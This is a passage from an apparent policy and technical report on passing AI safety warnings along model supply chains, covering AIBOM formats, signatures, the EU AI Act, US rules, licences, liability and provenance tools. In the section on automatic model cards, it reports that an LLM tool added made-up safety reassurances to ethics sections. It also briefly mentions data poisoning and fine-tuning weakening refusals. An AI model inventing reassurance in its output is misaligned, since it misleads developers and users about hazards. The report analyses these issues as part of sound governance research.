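None of these entries is mandatory in either format. SPDX requires only a model's supplier, version, download location, release date and primary purpose. The primary purpose is a category such as "model" or "data", not a description of suitable uses. In CycloneDX, the whole model card is optional. An AIBOM for the base model in the clinic case could therefore omit the sentence on drug dosages and still be valid.

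The fields also differ in how much they can convey. The SPDX field for limitations accepts any text, so the sentence on dosages would fit. The field for safety risk accepts only one of four levels, from "low" to "serious". A software firm that read "medium" would not learn what could go wrong.

Rajbahadur and colleagues explain that the working group's early drafts tried to cover every detail of an AI system and met resistance, because most organisations don't keep such records. The group therefore required only a few facts that were likely to exist already. It created a single field for documented biases instead of listing every possible form of bias. This probably helped adoption, but it means that the format has a place for warnings without prompting anyone to look for hazards.

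The group itself mainly checked whether the fields could hold the information people wanted. Before the release, researchers interviewed ten practitioners who had not seen the proposed fields. Almost everything the practitioners asked for had a place in the new format, except details of configuration and deployment. But one engineer at a start-up said "we usually deprioritize documentation", and adding a field won't change that.

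A trial at a large multinational software company came closer to testing actual use. In 2024 its staff found that an AIBOM could supply 60% of the fields in the company's existing model cards. For models made by others, automatic collection from websites such as Hugging Face could fill 40% of the AIBOM's fields, and a person would have to find or write the rest. The paper does not report whether the fields filled automatically included a model's limitations.

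### Official guidance on AI

CISA's update applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. CISA mentions that the contents of model cards and data cards might be useful, and refers readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven G7 countries issued this guidance with the European Commission. They had outlined the idea a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). The new guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

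The G7 guidance sets out 50 elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several could help a warning survive. The "model description" element covers a model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage, including the model it was fine-tuned from. Another element can link to the model card or system card. The system-level elements cover the intended area of use, such as healthcare.

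But limitations are only one part of one element. An author could fill in "model description" by describing only the model's abilities, and a program that checks for empty fields would accept it. The ten elements on datasets cover sources, licences, statistics and sensitive data, but none is specifically for known biases or gaps. The university in the clinic case could complete all ten without mentioning that its notes came only from adult wards, although a careful author might include this in the description of the data's contents.

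The guidance concentrates on cybersecurity. Its suggested security metrics include a model's resistance to manipulation, but the performance group has no element for how often the model is wrong. The working group considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself. It recognised that this matters for AI agents but left the element out, partly because countries may cover the subject in safety rules.

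A bill of materials is harder to maintain for a product that uses a paid model on someone else's servers. The G7 guidance asks authors to record the external services to which a system sends data, so the list could at least name the provider. But CISA points out that online services change very often, and a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm the provider and the customer. It suggests customers could instead retrieve a snapshot automatically. If a product routes each request to one of several models, as HubSpot's does, even an accurate snapshot would not show which model produced a particular answer.

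### What AIBOMs on Hugging Face contain

Erfan and colleagues generated 97,940 AIBOMs, which show how much of this information software can collect from existing model pages. OWASP's tool writes a CycloneDX file for each model and scores its completeness out of 100.

| Part of the AIBOM | Points available | Average share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% |
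| Basic identification | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% |

Scores averaged 54.3 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, but they overstate how informative the files are. A file with the lowest recorded result in every part of the table would still earn 49.1 points. A 5% deduction for missing fields reduces this to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. Only 1.8 of the 49.1 points come from the model card, so a file could score over 40 without containing any warnings.

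Every file had a name, version and identifier, 73.1% had a licence and 39.4% named a training dataset. Only about one in six included technical limitations, and none had an entry for ethical considerations.

The tool probably caused that zero, like the one for intended use, since a few cards do have ethics sections. Its checklist includes names such as "safetyRiskAssessment" and "informationAboutTraining", which match fields in SPDX, but its output is in CycloneDX. It may therefore fail to map some of the information it finds to a field in the output. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect which fields appear. For example, almost every file had something in the description field, but only 211 files had more than placeholder text there.

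An AIBOM can therefore become another step at which safety warnings disappear. A base model's card might contain the sentence on dosages, but the tool could fail to copy it, and a software firm that read only the AIBOM would miss it. Erfan and colleagues advise developers not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete.

The fields scored in the published results also don't include the base model, which is what a downstream developer most needs to know. A hobbyist could fill in every field on the tool's checklist and still leave the software firm with no way to trace the summariser back to the company that wrote the warning.

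### What a signature proves

An AIBOM is only as reliable as the person or tool that wrote it, and someone could alter it later. A digital signature addresses the risk of alteration by showing that the holder of a particular key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

Suppose the company behind the base model signs an AIBOM that contains the sentence on dosages. If the hobbyist deleted the sentence and passed the file on, the signature would no longer match. But the hobbyist could write a new AIBOM for the quantised model without the sentence and sign that, and the new signature would be valid. CISA similarly says that a signature can assure recipients that they have the SBOM its author created, but that accuracy and completeness need other checks.

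*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends signatures to the whole process of making a model. The system signs the hashes of the training data, training code, weights and settings, and records how each was used to make the next. If someone replaced the weights after training, a check would reveal the change. The system could also identify every model trained with a particular dataset or piece of code.

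Safronov and colleagues present TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Its hashes can expose changes an attacker makes after the data is signed, but not harmful examples that were already there. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure, and they leave for later the problem of withdrawing signatures when someone discovers that a dataset is faulty. LAION-5B was such a dataset, and a signed record would have helped developers find the affected models but not correct them.

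The TAIBOM paper's comparison with other formats is partly out of date. It describes SPDX as treating datasets like ordinary files, with no special structure, but SPDX had included a Dataset profile since 2024. The paper also compares designs without measuring how well TAIBOM works in practice.

Vandendriessche and colleagues address a different weakness: a developer could sign a false statement about how they trained a model. Their platform, AIBoMGen, therefore does the training itself. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training in a closed environment, records what it used, calculates the hashes and signs the resulting AIBOM. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the record.

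In the paper's tests, producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. However, developers can't run their own code on the platform, and the prototype supports only a few kinds of task in one machine learning framework, TensorFlow. It covers only training, so the hobbyist in the clinic case would have no way to record the quantisation. The prototype also can't automatically link the AIBOMs of related models into a full lineage, which the paper leaves for future work.

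If the university had fine-tuned its summariser on such a platform, the software firm could be confident that the university had used a particular file of doctors' notes. The firm could not tell from the signature whether the notes were accurate or whether any were about children. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that poisoned or biased data would pass their checks if the file had a valid format.

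The strongest numbers in this area are for ordinary security flaws. Radanliev and colleagues built an automated system for secure research environments and tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes. They report that 96.2% of the matches it made between software components and known flaws were correct, which suggests that programs can do much of the matching, at least in a controlled setting. But the flaws were in the software around the model, such as its code libraries, and the figure does not count flaws the system missed.

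### Following a new hazard through the clinic case

The fragment below shows what the software firm's AIBOM might contain if everyone had done their part. It uses CycloneDX's field names but leaves out hashes, licences and most other details.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "summariser-q4",
      "name": "summariser-q4",
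      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
        {
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "summariser",
          "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
            {
              "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "base-model",
              "version": "2.0",
              "modelCard": { "considerations": {
                "technicalLimitations": [
                  "Not tested on drug dosages."
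                ]
              } }
            }
          ] }
        }
      ] }
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "records-app", "dependsOn": ["summariser-q4"] }
  ]
}
```

The last lines record that the firm's application, "records-app", depends on the hobbyist's quantised model, "summariser-q4". That model's ancestor is the university's "summariser", whose ancestor is the company's "base-model". The company's warning is in the entry for "base-model".

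Now suppose the company discovers that version 2.0 sometimes drops decimal points, so that "2.5 mg" becomes "25 mg". The news could reach the clinic as follows:

1. The company publishes a machine-readable notice that names version 2.0 of the base model.
2. The software firm's scanner compares the notice with its AIBOM, including the ancestors, and finds a match.
3. The firm publishes a VEX document with the status "under investigation" and tests its summariser on notes that contain decimal doses.
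4. The summariser makes the same mistake. The firm changes the status to "affected" and advises customers to check every dose against the original notes.
5. The clinic's computer staff receive the document and tell the doctors.

If the hobbyist had not named the university's model, the AIBOM would end at "summariser-q4" and the second step would fail because the scanner would find no match for the base model. Comparing hashes wouldn't help, because quantisation produces a different file. The firm might even take the lack of a match as proof that its product was safe. If the AIBOM had listed the base model as unknown, the firm would at least have known that it couldn't rule out the hazard. Such gaps would be common, since many derivatives on Hugging Face do not declare their base model.

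The first step could fail even with a complete lineage. The public databases behind ordinary SBOM scanning cover security flaws, which an attacker could exploit. A tendency to drop decimal points is dangerous even without an attacker, but it might never get an entry. The G7 guidance includes an element for links to information about a model's known vulnerabilities, but does not set up a system for reporting such hazards. If the company only added a sentence to its model card, the scanner would have no entry to match, and the firm's AIBOM would still contain the older, milder warning.

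A "not affected" status is also harder to justify for a model than for ordinary software. A software producer can often show that its program doesn't contain the faulty code or never runs it. Nobody can tell by inspecting the summariser's weights whether the fault survived fine-tuning, so the firm would need test results.

Doctors do not read AIBOMs or VEX documents, so in the final step someone at the clinic has to turn the status "affected" into an instruction doctors will see. The firm could avoid some of the delay by showing the warning in the application, beside every summary that contains a dose.

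## Who is legally required to pass the information on?

A developer who leaves a hazard out of a model card or an AIBOM has usually broken no law. Some laws do create duties to pass on safety information, but each duty applies only between two particular parties. When a warning has to pass through several parties, the law may require one of them to pass it on but not the next.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is a "provider", and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". In the clinic case, the software firm is a provider and the clinic is a deployer. The Act's term "general-purpose AI model" is close to what others call a foundation model. A system is "high-risk" if it has a listed use, such as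 sorting job applications, or if it is a product (or a safety component of one) that needs outside assessment under laws such as those on medical devices.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Legislators said they delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The four duties that matter most for safety documentation now start on different dates.

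| Duty | Who must inform whom | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider informs companies that build the model into a system | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | System provider informs people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 25(2) and (4) | Original provider or supplier informs the provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

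In the last two rows, the earlier date is for systems with a listed use, and the later date is for systems covered by product safety law. Only the first two duties apply in December 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53.

Some high-risk systems may never have to comply. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the start date and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards, it can keep selling that system under the old rules. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

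### From the model's developer to the product maker

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model provider must give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and must keep that information up to date. Of the duties that now apply, this one comes closest to requiring a hazard note.

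*Annex XII* of the Act also sets out the documentation's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, licence, size, input formats and the origin of its training data. It doesn't list known limitations, hazards or safety test results. Article 53 does require evaluation results in a separate set of documents, but the provider gives those to regulators on request. A provider that supplied only the listed items could still breach the general duty to explain limitations, but a regulator could more easily prove that an item was missing than that an explanation was inadequate.

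Many providers use the standard Model Documentation Form from the Code of Practice, a voluntary agreement that the Commission published in July 2025. Chae and colleagues describe the form as a kind of model card that covers training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Signatories also promise to answer further questions from downstream companies, normally within 14 days. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they comply. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so signing does not prove compliance.

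A provider does not have to give downstream companies this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Most of the models in the audits of Hugging Face are far smaller than that. For them, a model card's section on limitations is voluntary in the EU if the licence qualifies as free and open-source. A licence with a use policy may not qualify, depending on its restrictions.

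The duty also rarely passes to people who modify models. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance of July 2025 treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the modifier has to document only the modification. The guidance's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation use a tiny fraction of that.

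Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare model that would probably pass the threshold. Cursor's figures imply that its own training used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base model did. But under Article 53, Cursor would owe documentation to companies that build Composer 2 into their own systems, not to a programmer who uses it inside Cursor's editor.

Computing power is also a poor guide to whether old safety claims still hold. In experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, even light, harmless fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals. Under the guidance, nobody who did such fine-tuning would have to tell the next developer about it.

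There is little evidence of how well providers comply. They can supply the documentation privately, so an audit of public web pages can't establish whether they have done so. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't measure compliance either, because it examined models released before the duty began. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

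The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets downstream companies report a model provider that has not given them the required information. A company must identify itself, give reasons for its complaint and explain why it qualifies to make one. Complaints could expose missing documents, but a small firm may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

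### Suppliers to high-risk systems

Article 25 comes closer to requiring people to pass on warnings. Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant, and a clinic starts using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. That use makes the assistant a high-risk system and the clinic its legal provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original company must cooperate with the clinic, which includes "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes". The Omnibus added those words, along with fines for breaking the rule.

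The original company can avoid the duty to pass information on by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This one-sentence warning is useful, but it could replace a detailed account of how the system fails. A clinic that ignored the warning would receive less information than one whose supplier had said nothing.

Article 25(4) separately covers companies that supply a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish tools and components under an open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company that releases an open model may therefore have no duty under Article 53 to give information to a firm that builds the model into a medical device, but still need a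 written agreement with that firm. It is hard to see how this would work when anyone can download the model without contacting the company.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how the information should be passed on when there are several suppliers. In one example, a company deploys an AI agent to analyse job applications. The agent's maker has combined several companies' models, and the agent also calls a web search service. The company that deploys the agent can't sign an agreement with every supplier, because it doesn't know who they all are. The search service may not know that an agent is using it to assess job applicants.

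Schnurr therefore recommends that each company make an agreement with its direct supplier, which would collect the information it needed from its own suppliers. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) is "largely silent on these upstream flows", so the duty between suppliers would depend on their private contracts. He also wants to limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and to let them decline requests that are not necessary for compliance. He argues that without these limits, rules for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might refuse to serve hospitals.

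The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, though Schnurr states that the views are his own. His practical point is sound, since nobody can sign a contract with an unknown company. But his proposal relies on every company in the chain passing the information on, and downstream developers have a poor record of passing on even a copyright line. An earlier CERRE paper (2025) argued that after a product goes on sale, fixed roles become counterproductive and the law should encourage accountability across the whole chain. That approach would work better for newly discovered hazards, because the company that discovers one may be several contracts away from the product.

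### What deployers and users must be told

The strongest duty falls near the end of the chain, on the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's limitations, its accuracy and anything known or foreseeable that could make its use dangerous, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system works for particular groups of people. A hazard inherited from a base model belongs in the instructions if it affects the finished system, even if nobody upstream documented it. The provider therefore has a reason to look for hazards as well as to copy those already documented.

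But the instructions go to the deployer, which in the clinic case is the clinic, not the doctor. Article 4 could help the information reach the doctor. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support" that understanding, and the law now explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A clinic might comply by running a short training course, even if its doctors forgot the part about dosages.

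The duty to inform users directly is much narrower. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that this duty binds the provider, not the deployer. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark on generated text, images and sound. The deadline for systems already on sale passed on 2 December 2026. Neither rule requires anyone to tell users what the system gets wrong or which model is inside it. For example, a doctor could see a correct "AI-generated" label on every summary without being told that the system was never tested on doses.

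### Three American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 53. Chae and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law mainly covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Three narrower American rules show other ways to make a company pass documents on.

Federal agencies can make documentation a condition of sale. In December 2025 the White House budget office told them, in memorandum M-26-04, to ask sellers of large language models for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, and guidance for users. An agency can refuse to buy, which gives it more power over a supplier than most readers of a model card have. But the memorandum was meant to check that models are politically neutral and truthful, and a card could meet the request without listing many hazards. The documents also go to the agency,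 not to the public it serves.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was closer to the EU's approach. It required developers of systems that help make important decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, to give deployers a statement of known harmful uses, a summary of the training data and an account of known limitations. It named model cards and dataset cards as ways to do so. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before these duties had taken effect, so there is no evidence of compliance from before the delay. The 2024 text is an example of how such a duty can be drafted, not a guide to what developers must do now.

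The third rule is a 2024 US regulation known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, it has required makers of certified health record software to let users look up 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it, including its intended use, uses to avoid and known risks. If a hospital adds a tool from another company, the software must have a place for this information, but the rule does not require the other company to provide it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software makers. The requirements do not guarantee that doctors will read the information, but removing them would let software makers decide whether to make it available.

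### Licences and use policies as a private route

Where no statute applies, a developer can try to impose a duty through its own terms. This works best for paid access, because the customer agrees to a contract and the provider can cut off anyone who breaks it. For open models, Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy often has little legal force when the licence is a permissive one such as Apache or MIT. They give four reasons:

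- *Consent.* A permissive licence grants rights without asking anyone to agree to anything. A use policy is more like a contract, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to.
- *Notice.* A court is unlikely to hold a developer to a policy that neither the card nor the licence mentions, as with Alibaba's policy for Qwen.
- *Conflict.* The Apache licence grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing on a work. A separate document that forbids some uses contradicts it, and the licence may well prevail.
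- *Detection.* The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it.

The problem affects a large share of popular models. Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, while 17.8% had custom licences with a built-in use policy. They propose a version of the Apache licence for models that would include the use policy and would require people to keep the model card where Apache requires them to keep a copyright notice.

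The best reply is that a custom licence has many of the same weaknesses. It still relies largely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether model weights, which no human wrote, can be copyrighted. A custom licence also would not help a developer detect violations. On this view, the policy's effect depends on whether other people act on it. Chae and colleagues partly accept this. They respond to doubts about enforcement with measures outside the courts, such as making people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model, or letting a hosting site remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

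Both sides can be right because they have different readers in mind. A company with lawyers may avoid a forbidden use if there is any chance of a lawsuit, and a clear licence gives it a reason to keep the documents. Someone who intends to misuse a model will ignore any text. For an honest developer who never saw the policy, where it appears matters more than how it is worded.

### Liability for a missing warning

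Product liability law does not require anyone to pass on a model card, but leaving out safety information can increase a maker's risk of having to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Courts consider a product's labelling and instructions as well as its design when deciding whether it is defective, so a missing warning can count against the maker.

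If an injured patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once Article 13 applies, incomplete instructions might therefore help a patient win.

The directive concentrates liability near the end of the supply chain. Anyone who builds a component into a product is liable for the product's faults, even those the component caused. The component's maker can also be liable, unless it supplied free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. Product makers therefore have a strong reason to look for upstream warnings, but the directive gives hobbyists no reason to write them.

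Liability could also encourage the blanket disclaimers that Tang and colleagues' interviewees described. The directive's introductory text is meant to prevent this by stating that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A firm that knows its summariser invents doses could not rely on a disclaimer and would have to fix the summariser or add a check.

### Should the law cover people who modify models?

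Most of these rules do not apply to universities or hobbyists. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the dispute over whether to directly regulate anyone who modifies another developer's model. It does not cover companies that use a model unchanged.

The case for regulating people who modify a model is that their changes can undo the original developer's safety work. Someone can remove the model's refusals on purpose, or weaken them by accident while improving it for a legitimate task. The original developer can't foresee every modification, so rules that bind only that developer won't cover every risk. The person who makes a change is also the only one who knows what it was.

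The objections to regulating those who modify AI models are mostly practical. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. A regulator could not supervise them all, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Many also lack the access or information needed to assess the original model. A strict rule might stop useful work, such as adapting a model for healthcare, without making anyone safer.

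Legislators could instead require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by restricting what customers can change. Williams and colleagues expect such rules to be necessary, but warn that the rules could make developers too restrictive and would leave a regulator with no way to step in if the safeguards failed. Another option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, covering modifications in any rules for original developers, and preparing targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

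This debate is mainly about severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the duties might include testing a modified model for new abilities. Cost is a much stronger objection to testing than to a duty to name the base model and keep its warnings, which might take a hobbyist a few minutes. Enforcement is a problem for both duties, since a regulator would still have to find the hobbyist.

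### The clinic case under EU law

Suppose all four parties are in the EU and the base model is open and well below the systemic-risk threshold. If its licence qualifies as free and open-source, Article 53 did not require the company to write the sentence about drug dosages.

The university used far less than a third of the original computing power to fine-tune the summariser, so it does not become a model provider. The hobbyist, who only made the file smaller, does not become one either. Unless the licence requires them to keep the card, neither breaks these rules by publishing a model without the warning.

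The software firm's duties depend on what it says the summariser is for. If the firm sells the summariser only as a way to save time on paperwork, it may not be a medical device, and then the AI Act would probably not class it as high-risk. The firm would have to make sure the doctor knows the summaries come from AI, but the Act would not require the firm to mention doses.

A summariser sold to support treatment decisions is probably a medical device, and existing law on such devices already requires warnings about remaining risks. From August 2028 the firm would also have to follow Article 13, but it may never have to if it starts selling the summariser before then and does not significantly change the design. Two changes could also weaken this duty. The European Commission may limit Articles 13 and 25 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and has until August 2027 to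 specify which. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the list that determines how the Act applies to medical devices. Legislators have already moved machinery to the part of that list where Articles 13 and 25 do not apply directly.

The firm would need information from upstream to write proper instructions. Article 25(4) might require a written agreement with the hobbyist if the quantised model still counts as general-purpose. If fine-tuning has turned it into a specialised component, the open-source exemption applies and the hobbyist has no such obligation. Under Schnurr's reading, the hobbyist would have no obligation in either case, because downloading a file does not create the kind of contract he has in mind. The firm would have to trace the base model, find the sentence and test the doses itself.

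The clinic would receive the firm's instructions and would have to help its staff understand the system. If a doctor still relied on a wrong dose and it harmed a patient, the patient could sue the firm under the new directive, provided the firm had put the summariser on the market after 9 December 2026. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that the hobbyist's page had no warning.

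## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

In the clinic case, the law leaves the university and the hobbyist largely free to publish a model without the dosage warning. Developers, researchers and hosting sites have other remedies that don't depend on a regulator, but they have tried few of them on real users.

| Remedy | Test it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist writes fuller cards for other people's models | Recorded | A trial that measured downloads |
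| A language model writes the card | Recorded | A comparison with 48 existing cards |
| Software identifies an undeclared base model | Linked | Tests on models with known parents |
| Software recommends a compatible licence | Carried (licence terms only) | A calculation on existing conflicts |
| A hosting site copies warnings from parent to child | Carried | None, only a proposal |
| Makers of derivatives update or replace the card | Valid | None, only a proposal |

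None of these remedies would put a warning in front of the doctor.

### Adding cards to other people's models

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards change how often people download a model. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, all with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words. The team published 26 in one week and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

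Downloads of the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the first, larger batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as its control group (2.4%). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control models too. Better cards may attract users, but the sample was small and only one of the two batches showed a clear rise.

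Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that the cards made anyone safer. New users might come for clear instructions on running the model and never read about its limitations. A good warning should also deter some people. If the university had read the company's sentence on dosages and chosen another model, the warning would have worked by reducing downloads.

Each card in the trial took about 40 minutes to write, so cards for 5,000 models would take one person roughly two years of full-time work. A hosting site could pay someone to do this for its most popular models, but not for all of the nearly three million on Hugging Face. Forty minutes is also too short to test a model seriously, so these cards mostly collect what people already know.

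### Cards written by a language model

A language model can write model cards much faster than a person can. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested this approach on 48 popular base models that already had long, detailed cards. The researchers removed each card and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the other files in the repository, along with any research paper about the model. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files contained no answer.

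Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54.17%) had no factual errors, and the other 22 each had errors in one to three of its 34 sections. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, judged the cards, and the researchers did not verify the errors the models flagged. The score also excludes omissions, so a card with no caveats could count as entirely correct.

Omissions particularly affected warnings. The caveats section was empty in 12 generated cards, compared with three of the originals, although the generated cards listed out-of-scope uses slightly more often, in 32 cases against 29. Many caveats seem to come from research papers. When Toma and colleagues withheld the paper for the 26 models that had one, the caveats section was empty in 14 of the new cards. Few hobbyists write a paper about a quantised model, so the tool would probably provide the least information about the models that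 already have the least documentation.

The team's other tool rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template. It kept a median of 93.8% of the original information, but it added made-up text to the ethics section of 15 of the 48 cards. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original, and invented reassurance like this could do more harm than an empty section.

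For a derivative model, the most useful input to such a tool would be the parent model's card. Toma and colleagues left derivatives out of their test because derivatives' cards often repeat text from the base model's card. Their example is a quantised copy of Llama 2 whose card combines material from both models, so at least some people who quantise models already copy text across by hand.

### Required templates

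A hosting site could refuse to publish a model until its author fills in a limitations section. No major site appears to have tried this, and results from optional templates are discouraging, since most of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found still contained the template's own instructions. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues believe that forcing developers to document their models is "doomed to fail" (*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, 2025). They compare it to documenting code, which everyone encourages and few people do. A rule for new uploads would also not affect the millions of models already online.

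Templates seem to work better when software can fill them in. Training tools that estimate carbon emissions generated about 85% of the few environmental impact sections in Liang and colleagues' data. These sections became more common over time, while limitations sections became rarer. A training tool could record the base model and training data in the same way. It could also add a modest but accurate warning that it had run no safety tests.

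### Finding the base model in the weights

Volunteers in a Hugging Face campaign have tried to restore missing links by hand, proposing corrections to other people's metadata. Software can now do some of this work by comparing models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained from scratch.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that compares samples of weights from the same positions in different models to identify a model's parent. It takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. With so few tests, the true success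 rate could be as low as about 79%, and the false-match rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold for declaring a match because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed link. That makes sense in a dispute over copying, but for a developer looking for warnings, a missed link is worse. Reading an irrelevant model card takes a few minutes, while missing the right one could leave a hazard unnoticed. A cautious developer should therefore also follow up matches that the tool labels "suggestive, not conclusive".

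The software firm in the clinic case could use the tool to scan the hobbyist's file. Quantisation does not hide a model's origin. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The firm could then find the company's card without relying on the hobbyist or the university to name their sources. But this would work only if the base model was among the 37 in the tool's database, and the firm would still not find the university's card.

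*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models that differ in size, design or vocabulary. It describes each model's layers in terms of the tokens the models share, then measures the angle between the two sets of layers. An angle of 0 means the models match, and unrelated models are close to a right angle (1.57 radians). A 4-bit copy was 0.258 radians from its original, and a lightly fine-tuned version was 0.018 away.

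On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, Spanner identified 96.7% of the related pairs at a threshold that allows 1% false positives. One of the two pairs it missed involved a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training it at length on the outputs of bigger models. Ritch argues that the benchmark is wrong about the other pair, because the model's own card lists a different parent. Benchmarks in this field often lack a reliable record of which models were made from which. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treated similar weights as one sign of a parent-child relationship, and a benchmark built that way would favour methods that compare weights.

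A 1% error rate also becomes a problem in a large search. Comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches for someone to check. Ritch puts the computing cost of comparing 1,000 medium-sized models with one another at only $30, not counting the time to download them. Ritch used the method on real Hugging Face models and found several whose declared parents may be wrong.

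Neither tool can detect when a model was trained only on another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights. Spanner also cannot determine which of two related models came first. The order matters for safety because faults pass only from the original model to the one derived from it.

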